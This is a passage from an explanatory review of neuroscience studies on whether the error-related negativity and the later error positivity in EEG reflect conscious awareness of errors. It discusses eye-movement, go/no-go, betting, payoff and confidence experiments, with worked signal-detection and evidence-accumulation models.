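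In the second experiment, the negative wave averaged −1.2 microvolts after reported errors, −0.5 after unreported errors and −1.25 after correct movements. By the usual standard, reported errors therefore produced no ERN, because the wave was no larger than after correct movements. When Wessel and colleagues equalised the number of trials of each type, the wave after reported errors became slightly larger than the one after correct movements. Even so, the clearest finding in this experiment is that unreported errors produced an unusually small wave, which does not show that reported errors produced an ERN. In the first experiment, reported errors did produce a larger wave than correct movements.

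In both experiments, the eye movements were also smaller in unreported errors than in reported ones. If larger errors produce a larger ERN, the size of the movement could explain some of the ERN difference that Wessel and colleagues attribute to awareness. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the students in the 2001 experiment showed a similar difference in eye movement size without a reliable difference in the ERN.

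Wessel and colleagues also looked at how long people took to judge their responses, assuming that slower judgements were less certain. In the second experiment, people with a larger ERN judged their errors faster (r = −.63 for reported errors and −.57 for unreported ones). Within individuals, the ERN was larger before fast judgements than before slow ones for reported errors, but not for unreported ones. The researchers found no link between the ERN and judgement time in the first experiment.

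They conclude that the ERN is one of several inputs to awareness, along with what people see and feel of their own movement. On this view, a larger ERN makes a person more likely to notice the error but doesn't guarantee it. An ERN could then still follow an unreported error, although it should be smaller on average than after a reported error.

### Theta activity

A standard average could also miss a difference that another analysis would find. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Error-related negativity and error awareness in a Go/No-go task*. Their 31 participants did the two-rule word task, but rated their response after every trial. They reported 81% of their errors.

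The ordinary ERN averaged −1.32 microvolts after reported errors and −1.09 after unreported ones, but the difference was not significant (p = .61). Both were more negative than the wave after correct presses, which averaged 0.24 microvolts. The researchers then looked at theta activity, the part of the EEG that rises and falls about four to eight times a second, which earlier work had linked to the ERN. When they filtered out everything else, the ERN was larger after reported errors than after unreported ones (−1.18 against −0.70 microvolts, p = .032). Theta power, the strength of this rhythm, rose by 17% after reported errors and by 6% after unreported ones, a much more reliable difference.

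Wang and colleagues argue that the ERN does contribute to awareness, and that faster brain rhythms mask this in the ordinary average. Their filtered averages only modestly support this explanation, because the difference between reported and unreported errors was no smaller in the faster bands than in the theta band. It was 0.48 microvolts in the theta band and 0.50 and 0.60 microvolts in the two faster bands, all in the same direction. The differences in the faster bands were not significant because those bands varied more from person to person.

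The result for theta power is stronger but harder to place in time. One theta cycle lasts about 140 to 250 ms, and the measurement ran until 200 ms after the response. The measured power may therefore include activity from after the ERN, when brain signals are known to differ between reported and unreported errors.

The ordinary ERN result also doesn't rule out a difference between reported and unreported errors. People varied enough that the ERN could be up to about 1.2 microvolts larger after reported errors, or up to 0.7 microvolts smaller. That range includes the 0.7 microvolt difference in the second experiment by Wessel and colleagues, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict, although voltages from different laboratories are only roughly comparable.

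### Brain imaging

Early fMRI studies seemed to support the view that early error detection doesn't depend on awareness. Hester and colleagues introduced the two-rule word task in 2005 and scanned 13 people while they did it. The anterior cingulate cortex, a likely source of the ERN, was no more active after reported errors than after unreported ones. Klein, Endrass and colleagues (2007) scanned people during an antisaccade task and also found no difference in the anterior cingulate, but they found more activity in the left insula after reported errors.

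These samples were small, and larger ones gave a different result. *Examining the neural correlates of error awareness in a large fMRI study* (Dali, Brosnan and colleagues, 2022) reports that Hester's group found no difference in a second study with 16 people, but a third study with 27 people found more activity in the anterior cingulate cortex after reported errors than after unreported ones. A pooled analysis of all three samples (56 people) found the same. Dali and colleagues then scanned 402 people during a simplified version of the task with only one rule for holding back. People reported 86% of their errors, and activity was again higher after reported errors in the anterior cingulate cortex, as well as in the insula and the supplementary motor area.

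With 402 people, chance is not a plausible explanation for this difference. But because fMRI is slow, the difference could come from later activity rather than the ERN. The anterior cingulate cortex may also help to produce the Pe, which comes later. O'Connell and colleagues traced the Pe partly to an area of this cortex further forward than the source of the ERN. A larger Pe alone could therefore make the anterior cingulate cortex look more active after reported errors.

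The act of reporting also complicates the comparison, because people who noticed an error had to press a different button on the next trial, 1.5 seconds later. They responded with their right hand, and by far the largest area of difference in the scans was centred on the left postcentral gyrus, which processes touch from that hand. This suggests that the differences reflect the change of button as well as awareness of the error.

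### Slowing down after an error

In an experiment by Nieuwenhuis and colleagues, people slowed down only after errors they reported. Correct eye movements took 349 ms to start after a reported error and 321 ms after an unreported one, compared with 323 ms for correct movements overall. The ERN was about equally large after both kinds of error, so Nieuwenhuis and colleagues concluded that the process behind it does not directly cause people to slow down.

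The second experiment by Wessel and colleagues found the same pattern (258 ms after reported errors, 238 ms after unreported errors and 241 ms after correct responses). Their slower-paced first experiment found no general slowing after errors, perhaps because people had time to recover before the next trial.

Other tasks give different results. In the large fMRI study, people slowed by 19 ms after unreported errors and by only 6 ms after reported ones. Dali and colleagues think this is specific to the task, because people who miss an error may still be waiting for the next stimulus that requires them to hold back. *Characterizing the behavioural correlates of error awareness* (2026), which introduced a task designed to produce many unnoticed errors, found that awareness had little effect on speed or accuracy after an error. Slowing is therefore a poor guide to whether people use an error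 signal that they don't report.

### How the studies divide

The balance of published results has shifted over time. Maier (2008) called the evidence inconclusive, with one study finding a smaller ERN after undetected errors and three finding no such effect. In 2013, the review *Error awareness and the insula* reported that researchers had long assumed that awareness did not affect the ERN, but that newer studies showed the two could vary together. Dali and colleagues cite six EEG studies in which awareness made no difference to the ERN and five in which it did.

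| No difference in the ERN | Larger ERN after reported errors |
|---|---|
| Nieuwenhuis and colleagues (2001) | Scheffers and Coles (2000) |
| Endrass and colleagues (2007) | Maier and colleagues (2008) |
| O'Connell and colleagues (2007) | Hewig and colleagues (2011) |
| Steinhauser and Yeung (2010) | Wessel and colleagues (2011) |
| Dhar and colleagues (2011) | Shalgi and Deouell (2012) |
| Endrass and colleagues (2012) | |

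Six against five is close to an even split, and the count depends on how the studies are classified. *Error awareness and the insula* places the study by Steinhauser and Yeung on the other side, which would make it five against six. Wang and colleagues mention another study, by Hughes and Yeung, that is hard to classify. It found no average difference in the ERN between reported and unreported errors, but on single trials the ERN was larger the more clearly people perceived their error.

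The type of task explains some of the disagreement. According to Wang and colleagues, the ERN tends to be larger after reported errors than after unreported ones in flanker tasks, but not in tasks that require people to hold back a response, such as go/no-go tasks. They suggest that strong response conflict after a flanker error could increase both the ERN and the chance that the person notices the error. In a go/no-go task, the correct response is to do nothing, so little competes with the error.

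But conflict can't explain why antisaccade experiments have produced both results. Neither can faint or masked stimuli, though they may explain some of the other positive findings. The disagreement between Nieuwenhuis and Wessel is the hardest to resolve, because their participants did nearly the same task and could see the circle clearly. In Wessel's second experiment, people still reported their errors differently than in Nieuwenhuis's. Nieuwenhuis counted an error as unreported whenever a person did not press the space bar, and 60% of errors went unreported. Wessel required an answer on every trial, and 38% of errors went unreported in the first experiment and 32% in the second.

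## Whether unreported errors were really unnoticed

People may notice or suspect some of the errors they don't report, and these errors alone could produce the average ERN in the experiments above. How much of the evidence this explains depends on how people decide whether to report an error.

### One signal and a reporting threshold

In their 2013 review, Shalgi and Deouell describe that decision with signal detection theory, a theory of decisions based on noisy evidence. After each response, the brain has some evidence that the response was wrong. Errors produce more of this evidence on average, but the amount varies from trial to trial, so some errors produce less than some correct responses do. The person reports an error when the evidence exceeds their reporting threshold.

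Suppose the evidence is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 0 after correct responses and 2 after errors. The units are arbitrary. A person with a threshold of 2 fails to report half of their errors and wrongly reports 2.3% of their correct responses. The mean evidence on the trials below a threshold $c$ is:

$$E[x \mid x < c] = \mu - \frac{\varphi(c-\mu)}{\Phi(c-\mu)}$$

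Here $\mu$ is the mean over all trials of that kind, $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point, and $\Phi$ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. For errors, $c-\mu$ is 0, so the formula gives 2 − 0.399/0.5 = 1.20. For correct responses, it gives 0 − 0.054/0.977, or about −0.06.

| Trials | Share | Mean evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reported errors | 50% of errors | 2.80 |
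| Unreported errors | 50% of errors | 1.20 |
| Unreported correct responses | 98% of correct responses | −0.06 |
| Errors with evidence below 0.5 | 7% of errors | 0.06 |
| Correct responses with evidence below 0.5 | 69% of correct responses | −0.51 |

Now suppose that the size of the ERN equals the evidence. This imaginary person then has only one error signal, and their reports depend on it completely. A researcher who averages the unreported errors will still find a clear ERN and may conclude that the brain registers errors unconsciously. The ERN and the reports appear to dissociate because the researcher has split a graded quantity into two categories and averaged within one of them. About 68% of the unreported errors have evidence above 1, a level that only 16% of correct responses reach. Someone with that much evidence might well have said "possibly wrong" if the experiment had allowed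 it.

The researcher could remove these doubtful cases by keeping only trials with evidence below 0.5, which the person would confidently call correct. The gap between errors and correct responses then shrinks from 1.26 to 0.57. A gap remains because the errors that are left cluster near the top of that range, while the correct responses spread much lower. A small ERN after confidently missed errors would therefore not prove that there is a second, unconscious signal either.

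### What the threshold leaves unexplained

The same model predicts a much larger ERN after reported errors (2.80) than after unreported ones (1.20). The difference is at least 1.60 at any threshold. For example, the two means are 2.29 and 0.47 with a threshold of 1, and 3.53 and 1.71 with a threshold of 3. The threshold can explain why unreported errors produce an ERN at all, but not why the 2001 eye-movement study and its successors found ERNs of about equal size after reported and unreported errors.

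Reports might depend mostly on information other than the ERN. If the ERN and the total evidence correlated at only 0.3 across errors, the average ERN would be 2.24 for reported errors and 1.76 for unreported ones, a difference that a small experiment could easily miss. But accepting this explanation means abandoning most of the original objection, because errors with total evidence below 0.5 would still produce an average ERN of 1.42. The brain would therefore be registering errors that the person confidently denied.

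Some people may also be so unsure of their performance that their reports are close to guesses. Shalgi and Deouell point out that this contaminates both categories, because some reported errors then come with little awareness and some unreported errors come with a good deal of it. If the ERN reflects awareness, this mixing brings the average ERNs of the two categories closer together. If the reports were pure guesses, the two averages would be equal whatever the ERN reflected.

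Contamination of this kind is hard to detect in the recordings. Dumsky and colleagues found that the later signal, the Pe, was of intermediate size when people guessed at a hidden target. That could mean an intermediate signal on every guess, or a full signal on some guesses and none on others. They looked for two clusters of participants and found none, but noted that such clusters are hard to identify in noisy data.

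### Betting on having been right

Shalgi and Deouell (2012), in *Is any awareness necessary for an Ne?*, had people bet money on their judgements to separate doubtful reports from confident ones. (Ne is another name for the ERN.) The 22 students they analysed saw three shapes side by side for 120 ms. They pressed "yes" if one of the shapes was the current target, or if the left or right shape matched the middle one, and "no" otherwise. They had to wait to respond until a cross changed colour, 400 ms after the shapes disappeared, because a delay makes people miss more of their errors. The target shape changed every 22 trials.

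Between 500 and 700 ms after the key press, a screen showed the student's answer, and the student clicked "correct" or "error". The student then bet one, two or three credits on that judgement, winning them if it was right and losing them if it was wrong. Students could earn about $7 on top of a fixed payment, which they could not lose. Each student did 16 blocks of 88 trials.

Students bet on whether their judgement of their answer was right, so a high bet on "correct" after an error indicates that the student was sure they had made no mistake.

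Students answered correctly on 85.9% of trials and reported 50.1% of their errors. They also reported errors after about 2% of their correct responses. The worked example above has almost the same reporting rates, but this doesn't test the model, because some threshold and distance between the means would fit any such pair of rates.

Students did bet more when they were more certain. Their answers were right 91% of the time when they went on to bet high, 75% when they bet medium and 53% when they bet low. They also answered more slowly before low bets, and every student said afterwards that they had bet according to how certain they felt.

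| Trials analysed | Students | ERN after reported and unreported errors | Unreported errors and correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bets | 22 | No reliable difference (p = .09) | Errors overall gave a larger wave than correct responses (p < .001) |
| High bets only | 12 | Larger after reported errors (p < .01) | No reliable difference (p = .68) |
| Low bets only | 8 | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

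When all bets were included, the study reproduced the classic result that the ERN did not differ reliably between reported and unreported errors. Among high bets, only reported errors produced an ERN. When students were sure they had been right but were wrong, the wave looked like the one after correct responses. After low bets, correct responses, reported errors and unreported errors all produced similar waves of intermediate size.

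The analysis of high bets includes only students with more than 20 usable trials of each kind of error. Only three students had enough high bets and enough low bets on both kinds of error, so Shalgi and Deouell could not compare high and low bets within the same people. They compared nine confident students, who had enough high-bet errors but few low-bet ones, with eight unconfident students, who had enough low-bet errors. This comparison used all of each student's bets.

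The two groups had similar waves after correct responses and after reported errors. After unreported errors, the wave was larger in the unconfident students than in the confident ones (p < .05). It was about as large as after reported errors in the unconfident students, but no larger than after correct responses in the confident students. The groups reported similar shares of their errors, 52% in the confident group and 45% in the unconfident one, so the reports alone would not have shown this difference. Shalgi and Deouell think the difference explains why studies disagree, since each has its own mixture of confident and unconfident people.

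Bets measure boldness as well as certainty. Someone who thinks a judgement is 70% likely to be right gains 1.2 credits on average from a bet of three and 0.4 from a bet of one. A high bet earns more on average whenever the judgement is more likely right than wrong, so a low bet is partly a sign of caution. Shalgi and Deouell reply that differences in boldness alone would not appear in a brain signal recorded at the moment of the response. This is reasonable, but the unconfident students also made more errors (17.5% against 12.1%), and their errors may have been of a different kind.

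A smaller result in the paper avoids these differences between people by comparing responses within each person. The eight unconfident students made enough correct responses with both high and low bets for this comparison. Their negative wave was larger before low bets than before high ones (p < .05). Since all of these responses were correct, the wave must have varied with something other than actual errors, and the student's doubt is an obvious candidate.

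### Confident misses and lost information

Faulty perception could explain why the ERN is missing after confident misses, as it could explain the results of Scheffers and Coles. A student who mistakes one shape for another has good reason to bet high. The error is then a mistake rather than a slip, so the ERN would be missing whether or not it depends on awareness.

Shalgi and Deouell consider this unlikely, because the shapes were easy to see and accuracy was above 85%. But high overall accuracy is weak evidence about the trials that students got wrong. The shapes appeared for only 120 ms, about 5 degrees to either side of a cross that students had to keep looking at, and students also had to remember a target that kept changing. They could have missed a shape or forgotten the target on one trial in seven.

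The response times also suggest that many of the errors were mistakes. Hasty slips are usually faster than correct responses, as they were in the eye-movement experiments, but in this task errors were slower, at about 887 ms compared with 815 ms. The forced delay would have prevented many hasty answers, and the remaining errors may have been largely ones of perception or memory. Students also didn't make the quick corrections that showed, in the eye-movement task, that the brain had the right answer. Shalgi and Deouell do count a momentary lapse of attention as a slip, but a student whose attention lapses while the shapes are on the screen may never take in the information needed to answer correctly.

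Some theories of the ERN lead to the same prediction. *The Error-Related Negativity, Self-Monitoring, and Consciousness* describes the wave as resulting from a comparison between an unconscious representation of the ongoing action and a conscious representation of the intended one. The 2013 review by Shalgi and Deouell discusses a similar model, in which a fast unconscious route and a slower conscious route each work out a response, and the ERN arises when the two responses differ. In both accounts, the person has to be conscious of what they meant to do, but not of having made an error. A confident miss could then lack an ERN because the person never formed the right intention, which would not show whether the ERN can occur without awareness of the error.

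### Selecting trials by confidence

Suppose that the ERN contributes to people's confidence, as Wessel and colleagues proposed, so that a larger ERN makes them doubt their response more. A researcher who keeps only the errors where people were confident in their response then selects errors that happened to have a small ERN. In the worked example, this selection lowers the mean ERN from 1.20 to 0.06 without any change in how the brain produces the signal. The selection would therefore partly produce the finding. The finding would be evidence that the ERN and confidence are linked, but not that an ERN requires awareness.

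Shalgi and Deouell partly accept this. Their review suggests that the ERN may be a prerequisite for awareness rather than a reflection of it. Later information from the body and the senses would then bring the total over the threshold for awareness. If so, the lack of awareness results from the small ERN.

The selection in the betting study was also looser than in the worked example. The confident students bet high on 57% of their unreported errors (about 49 out of 86 each), whereas the cut at 0.5 keeps only 13% of unreported errors in the model. To keep 57%, the cut has to move to 1.43. The mean evidence is then 0.81 for confident misses, −0.15 for correct responses below the same cut, and 3.12 for high-bet reported errors chosen in the same way. With a single graded signal, the wave after confident misses should therefore be about 30% of the way from the wave after correct responses to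 the wave after reported errors. If the ERN were only loosely linked to reports, with the correlation of 0.3 used earlier, it should be about 70% of the way.

The recordings fit the 70% figure poorly, because reported errors differed greatly from confident misses (t = 3.26), while confident misses barely differed from correct responses (t = 0.42). The 30% figure is harder to exclude. If both comparisons were equally noisy, it would give a t of about 1.4 for confident misses against correct responses, and with only 12 people, chance could easily reduce that to 0.42. So the betting study is good evidence against an ERN that is mostly independent of awareness, provided the students' errors were slips, but it is too small to show that confidently missed errors produce no error signal.

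### Low statistical power

A 2012 review by Wessel, as Shalgi and Deouell summarise it, proposed a simpler explanation: the studies that found no difference in the ERN between reported and unreported errors had too few participants to detect one. In five of those studies, the ERN was slightly larger after reported errors, but the difference was not reliable.

The betting study reported "equal" ERNs across all bets, but the p-value was .09 and the average wave was smaller after unreported errors. If the true difference is as large as the one in that sample, an experiment would need about 55 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 15 people, as in the 2001 eye-movement study, the chance would be under a third.

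Orr and Hester (2012), in *Error-related anterior cingulate cortex activity and the prediction of conscious error awareness*, tested this explanation with brain imaging. They pooled the three small fMRI samples from Hester's group, 56 people in all, and found that the upper (dorsal) part of the anterior cingulate cortex was more active after reported errors than after unreported ones. The established view had been that activity in this region was necessary for people to detect an error consciously but did not predict whether they would.

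This is a good reason to distrust the null results from the two smallest samples, but it does not independently confirm the difference, because nearly half of the 56 people came from the third sample, which had already shown it. The later study of 402 people does provide independent confirmation, although fMRI is too slow to link the extra activity in either analysis to the ERN.

Shalgi and Deouell doubt that low statistical power can explain the whole pattern. Only some of the null studies found a difference in the expected direction, and O'Connell and colleagues found a slight one in the opposite direction. Shalgi and Deouell also argue that the classic result isn't just a null finding, since most of these studies reliably found a larger wave after unreported errors than after correct responses.

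Contamination could answer this second objection, because the threshold model predicts such a wave. But in the model, reported and unreported errors differ by more (1.60) than unreported errors and correct responses do (1.26), so an experiment sensitive enough to find the smaller difference should usually find the larger one. Averages over many correct responses are less noisy, which makes the smaller difference slightly easier to find. Even so, a threshold and a small sample do not easily explain a study that clearly found the smaller difference and no sign of the larger one. Such a study fits better with an ERN that is only loosely linked to reports, or with reports that were close to guesses.

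The two groups of studies also don't differ in an obvious way that would make one more contaminated than the other. Shalgi and Deouell's review found no systematic difference in design that would discourage reporting, and people reported similar shares of their errors in both groups. Shalgi and Deouell's own two groups of students had similar reporting rates but different levels of confidence. This might also explain the results of the other studies, but nobody measured bets in them.

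People can also report few errors because their threshold for reporting is strict or because their evidence of an error is weak. Averaging the signal over all errors, reported or not, can distinguish these causes. Weak evidence lowers this average, while a strict threshold leaves it unchanged because it only affects which errors are reported. In a study by Dumsky and colleagues, 12 of 33 participants reported few of the errors they made when the target was hidden. The Pe averaged over all errors was smaller in these 12 people, which suggests weaker evidence, though the group was small.

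### Forgetting before the report

People may also notice an error but forget it before they can report it. The delay is short in most experiments, but the person often has something else to do in the meantime. Rabbitt's participants reported far fewer errors when the next stimulus followed quickly.

If the person in the worked example forgets half of the errors that exceed the threshold, unreported errors make up 75% of all errors, and the person noticed a third of these. The mean evidence for unreported errors then rises from 1.20 to 1.73, while the mean for reported errors stays at 2.80. Even this high rate of forgetting does not close the gap between the two means.

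The go/no-go task from Hester's group is especially prone to this problem, because people can report an error only when the next word appears. They must remember the error and break a habit they have practised for hundreds of trials. Dali and colleagues counted an error as unreported if the person made the usual press on both the error trial and the next trial. They counted any other pattern as a report, so an error was also classed as "aware" if the person failed to respond to the next word.

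The researchers excluded 37 people who never reported an error. Some may have had an extremely strict threshold for reporting errors, and others may have forgotten the instruction to report them. Milder cases probably remained, since the remaining participants each reported between 22% and 99% of their errors.

The betting task reduces forgetting by showing people their answer again, though the shapes are gone by then. Klein and colleagues recommend asking people to signal an error as fast as they can, which leaves less time to forget and records when they noticed. An error button biases people towards not reporting errors, so researchers could also ask for a judgement on every trial. Together, the two measures would catch errors that people noticed but failed to signal in time, and errors they signalled and then forgot.

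### A design that would show a signal without awareness

To show an error signal without awareness, researchers would first need errors for which the brain had the right answer. The eye-movement task provides these, as people's quick corrections show. Adding a bet or a confidence rating to every trial of that task would combine the best features of the 2001 study and the betting study. If people corrected errors while confident they had made none, and those errors produced no ERN, its absence would be hard to explain by saying the brain had lost the right answer.

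The confidence scale would need many steps to deal with the selection problem. In the worked example, mean evidence differs by 0.57 between errors and correct responses among all trials with evidence below 0.5. If the researcher keeps only trials with evidence between 0 and 0.5, the means differ by only 0.05 (0.29 after errors and 0.24 after correct responses). If a single signal drives both the ERN and the rating, comparing trials with the same rating should remove most of the ERN, and a finer scale should remove more. An ERN driven by a separate unconscious signal would remain.

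Real ratings are noisier than this, because people don't always give the same evidence the same rating. This noise would leave some difference even with a single signal, so researchers would have to estimate the noise and show that the remaining ERN is larger than the noise can explain. They would also have to match the trials on response time and eye-movement size, which differ between reported and unreported errors.

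Such an experiment would take a lot of recording. Shalgi and Deouell collected 1,408 trials from each student, and only 12 of the 22 had enough confident errors of both kinds. Several sessions per person would help, as would a larger sample chosen without regard to participants' confidence.

Asking people to judge their responses may also change the signal. Dumsky and colleagues cite a study in which people who had to do this produced larger negative waves after both errors and correct responses, perhaps because they paid more attention to their accuracy. Blocks of trials without judgements would show how large this effect is. If the ERN were still larger after errors than after correct responses when people had rated both with the same near-complete confidence, the brain would hold information about the error that the person could neither report nor bet on.

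## The late error signal and the decision to report

The threshold model requires a signal that grows with the evidence for an error. The ERN is a poor candidate, because several experiments found it about equally large after reported and unreported errors. The error positivity (Pe) is a better one, because most studies that compared the two kinds of error found a larger Pe after reported errors, even though their ERN results differed.

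This difference could arise because the Pe reflects the evidence people use to decide whether they made an error, or because it reflects the outcome of that decision. Comparing reported and unreported errors can't distinguish these explanations, because people mostly report the errors for which they have strong evidence. To distinguish them, an experiment has to change how readily people report errors without changing their evidence.

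### Paying people to move their threshold

In *Decision Processes in Human Performance Monitoring*, Steinhauser and Yeung (2010) used money to do this. Their 16 participants saw two boxes of black and white pixels for 160 ms and pressed a key to show which was brighter. The researchers adjusted the difficulty for each person so that participants made many errors and missed some of them. Half a second after the key press, the word "error?" appeared, and participants had one second to press the space bar if they thought they had been wrong.

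Each accurate judgement earned 2 points, and a point was worth a penny. Under the strict payoffs, people lost 10 points for wrongly reporting an error and 2 for missing one. Under the lenient payoffs, these penalties were swapped. To earn the most, a person should report an error under the strict payoffs only if it is more than 75% likely, but under the lenient payoffs whenever it is more than 25% likely.

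| | Lenient payoffs | Strict payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the brightness task | 35.0% | 31.9% |
| Errors that people reported | 82.1% | 43.3% |
| Correct responses that people reported as errors | 21.0% | 4.6% |

People distinguished errors from correct responses about equally well in both conditions, so the payoffs mainly moved the threshold.

If the Pe reflects the decision, it should be the same size after every reported error, whatever the payoffs. Its average over all errors should be larger under the lenient payoffs, because people reported nearly twice as many errors under those payoffs. If the Pe reflects the evidence, its average over all errors should be the same under both payoffs, but its average over reported errors should be larger under the strict payoffs, because only errors with strong evidence pass a high threshold. The table gives the Pe as the voltage after errors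 minus the voltage after correct responses.

| Errors in the average | Prediction if the Pe reflects the decision | Prediction if the Pe reflects the evidence | Measured Pe, lenient | Measured Pe, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | Larger under lenient payoffs | No change | 0.97 microvolts | 2.46 microvolts |
| Reported errors | No change | Larger under strict payoffs | 1.43 microvolts | 4.64 microvolts |

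The decision account's predictions are wrong in both rows. The evidence account correctly predicts the larger Pe after reported errors, and people whose threshold moved further showed a larger effect (r = .64). The ERN did not change reliably in either comparison.

The evidence account does not predict the increase over all errors. Steinhauser and Yeung point out that the Pe increased reliably more for reported errors (by 3.2 microvolts) than for all errors (by 1.5), so a general increase alone cannot explain the result. They found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis with equal numbers of trials.

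But this comparison may understate the effect of the general increase in the signal, which could account for most of the rise in the Pe after reported errors. With the reporting rates in this experiment, the threshold model predicts that moving the threshold, so that people report only errors with strong evidence, would make the Pe after reported errors only about a tenth larger. The averages over all errors suggest that the strict payoffs multiplied the whole signal by about 2.5, which alone would raise the Pe after reported errors from 1.43 to about 3.6 microvolts.

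The ERN also differed between reported and unreported errors in this experiment, although the payoffs did not affect it. Under the strict payoffs, it was larger after reported errors. Steinhauser and Yeung attribute this difference to how people made the errors. Reported errors took 376 ms on average, while unreported errors took 436 ms, about as long as correct responses. The reported errors were probably hasty slips, in which the correct response became active soon afterwards and produced conflict, while the unreported ones look more like mistakes about which box was brighter. The ERN could therefore be larger after reported errors even if people did not use it to decide what to report.

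### Predicting individual reports

If people base their reports on the evidence in the Pe, its size on a single trial should help predict whether they report that error. Steinhauser and Yeung trained a classifier to distinguish errors from correct responses, using the voltages at all the electrodes around 300 ms after the key press. The classifier gave each trial a score from 0 to 1. They then checked whether these scores also separated reported from unreported errors, which they had not trained the classifier to do.

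They did, with an AUROC of 0.62. The scores also separated correct responses that people wrongly reported as errors from other correct responses (0.61). The Pe therefore follows what people believe about their response, even when they are wrong.

Noise in the recordings could explain why the AUROC was only 0.62, well short of 1. At the electrode where the Pe was largest, errors and correct responses differed by only 2 microvolts on average, while the voltage varied between trials with a standard deviation of nearly 10 microvolts. Combining the electrodes reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. Reports may also depend partly on information that the Pe does not reflect.

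The researchers used the same method to measure the early signal, the ERN, on single trials. Its scores correlated with those for the Pe at 0.39 across all trials and 0.30 across errors alone. They concluded that the ERN and the Pe mostly carry different information about errors. However, noise in both measures lowers the correlation between them, so the true correlation is probably higher.

### Changing the evidence

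The Pe should also shrink when the evidence for an error is weaker. Steinhauser and Yeung (2012), in *Error awareness as evidence accumulation*, tested this by varying time pressure. Computer simulations by Steinhauser, Maier and Hübner had predicted that people would notice fewer of their errors when they respond slowly, even though they have more time to work out the correct response.

In the simulations, a person under less time pressure waits for more evidence before responding. If the response is still wrong, the evidence for it is already well ahead of the evidence for the correct one. The correct response then takes longer to catch up, so the conflict between the two is weaker and comes later. The same is true if people detect errors by noticing an urge to correct the response. In a fit of this second version to real data, only about 60% of these internal corrections led to a report.

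The experiment used the brightness task with 18 new participants. In one part, the researchers told participants to respond at least 50 ms faster than their average response time during practice. In the other, participants had 50 ms more than that average.

| | High time pressure | Low time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 33.1% | 21.5% |
| Errors that people reported | 81.7% | 76.6% |
| Time from error to report | 703 ms | 756 ms |
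| Pe after all errors | 1.81 microvolts | 1.25 microvolts |
| Pe after reported errors | 1.83 microvolts | 1.27 microvolts |
| ERN after all errors | −3.29 microvolts | −2.19 microvolts |

With less time pressure, the Pe was smaller and people took longer to report their errors. They also reported slightly fewer of them, although this difference was not quite reliable (p = .07). The lower reporting rate does not explain the smaller Pe, because the Pe also shrank among reported errors. The Pe was still smaller when the researchers compared trials with more similar response times.

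The ERN was a third smaller with less time pressure, a difference that fell just short of significance (p < .10). After Steinhauser and Yeung matched the response times, the difference was smaller and further from significance (p = .17). They treat the ERN as unaffected. Their experiment shows that the Pe changes with the evidence, but it only weakly supports the claim that the ERN does not.

### Conflict, masking and confidence

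Hughes and Yeung (2011) found a stronger dissociation in *Dissociable correlates of response conflict and error awareness in error-related brain activity*. They compared errors with two causes in a flanker task. In one condition, conflict from the flankers caused the errors, and in the other, a mask made the target hard to see. They matched the conditions for overall performance. The ERN was larger in the conflict condition, while the Pe hardly differed. Within the conditions, the Pe varied from trial to trial with people's awareness of their errors.

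Each signal therefore changed when the other did not. A single error signal continuing from the ERN into the Pe would not easily produce this pattern. The result also fits the earlier suggestion that conflict explains why some studies found a larger ERN after reported errors.

The brightness experiments asked only for a yes-or-no report. Boldt and Yeung (2015), in *Shared Neural Markers of Decision Confidence and Error Detection*, instead had people judge numbers of dots and rate each response on a six-point scale from "certainly wrong" to "certainly correct". The Pe was largest when people were sure they were wrong and shrank steadily as they became more confident that they were right. This relationship did not depend on whether the response was right.

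A steady decrease in the average could also come from a full Pe on some trials and none on others. But Boldt and Yeung found that brain activity associated with detecting errors predicted people's confidence in correct responses, including small differences between highly confident ones. A signal that marked only detected errors probably couldn't predict those differences.

Rausch (2020) disputes the idea that confidence and error detection share one mechanism, arguing that they have distinct EEG correlates. He reasons that if one mechanism produced both, confidence should be related to the ERN as well as the Pe, but the ERN did not predict confidence from trial to trial in the dot task. This is a bigger problem for a mechanism that includes both signals than for the narrower claim that the Pe reflects evidence people use for both kinds of judgement.

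### Evidence that accumulates after the response

Desender, Ridderinkhof and Murphy (2021), in *Understanding neural signals of post-decisional performance monitoring*, give the account its present form. They start from a standard model of decisions, in which the brain adds up noisy evidence until the total reaches a boundary:

$$x_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + v\,\Delta t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $x$ is the total so far, $v$ is the average rate at which evidence arrives, and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. In the brightness task, the person might choose the upper box when $x$ reaches $+a$ and the lower box when it reaches $-a$. The total keeps changing after the choice because the brain is still processing what the person saw.

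Suppose, using invented numbers, that the upper box is brighter, so the total $x$ rises by 0.1 per millisecond on average, and that the boundaries are at +10 and −10. Noise pushes the total to −10, and the person wrongly chooses the lower box. From there, the total returns to zero after about 100 ms and reaches +5 after about 150 ms. A person who reports an error once the total passes zero will therefore report it sooner than one who waits for +5, and will report errors more often when time is limited. If the boundaries are at +15 and −15, as they might be under low time pressure, the return to zero takes about 150 ms. This is why people who respond more cautiously can be slower to notice their errors.

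Confidence ratings require only more thresholds. The person compares the total with several thresholds instead of one, and each range between adjacent thresholds corresponds to a rating.

Desender and colleagues suggest that the later evidence could come from the stimulus, a memory of it, response conflict, signals from the body, or the time the decision took. The brain might use this evidence to continue the original comparison between upper and lower, or to start a new one between "I was right" and "I was wrong". In their simulations, both versions detected errors equally well, so we can't tell from people's accuracy in reporting errors which one they use.

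The shape of the Pe fits this account. Murphy, Robertson and colleagues (2015), in *Neural evidence accumulation persists after choice to inform metacognitive judgments*, found that the Pe builds up gradually before people report an error. It is smaller or absent when they don't detect the error. A similar wave over the same part of the scalp builds up before ordinary decisions and peaks at about the time of the response. Steinhauser and Yeung also cite an experiment by Murphy's group in which the timing of the Pe on individual trials predicted when people reported the error.

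Accumulation may also help explain the puzzling result of the payoff experiment. If people stop gathering evidence once they have enough to report an error, a low threshold limits how large the Pe can get. The average Pe over all errors would then be smaller under the lenient payoffs, as it was. With this limit added, the threshold model predicts a Pe about 1.5 times as large under the strict payoffs as under the lenient ones, both over all errors and over reported errors. The measured ratios were about 2.5 and 3.2, respectively, so the model predicts the direction of the difference but underestimates its size.

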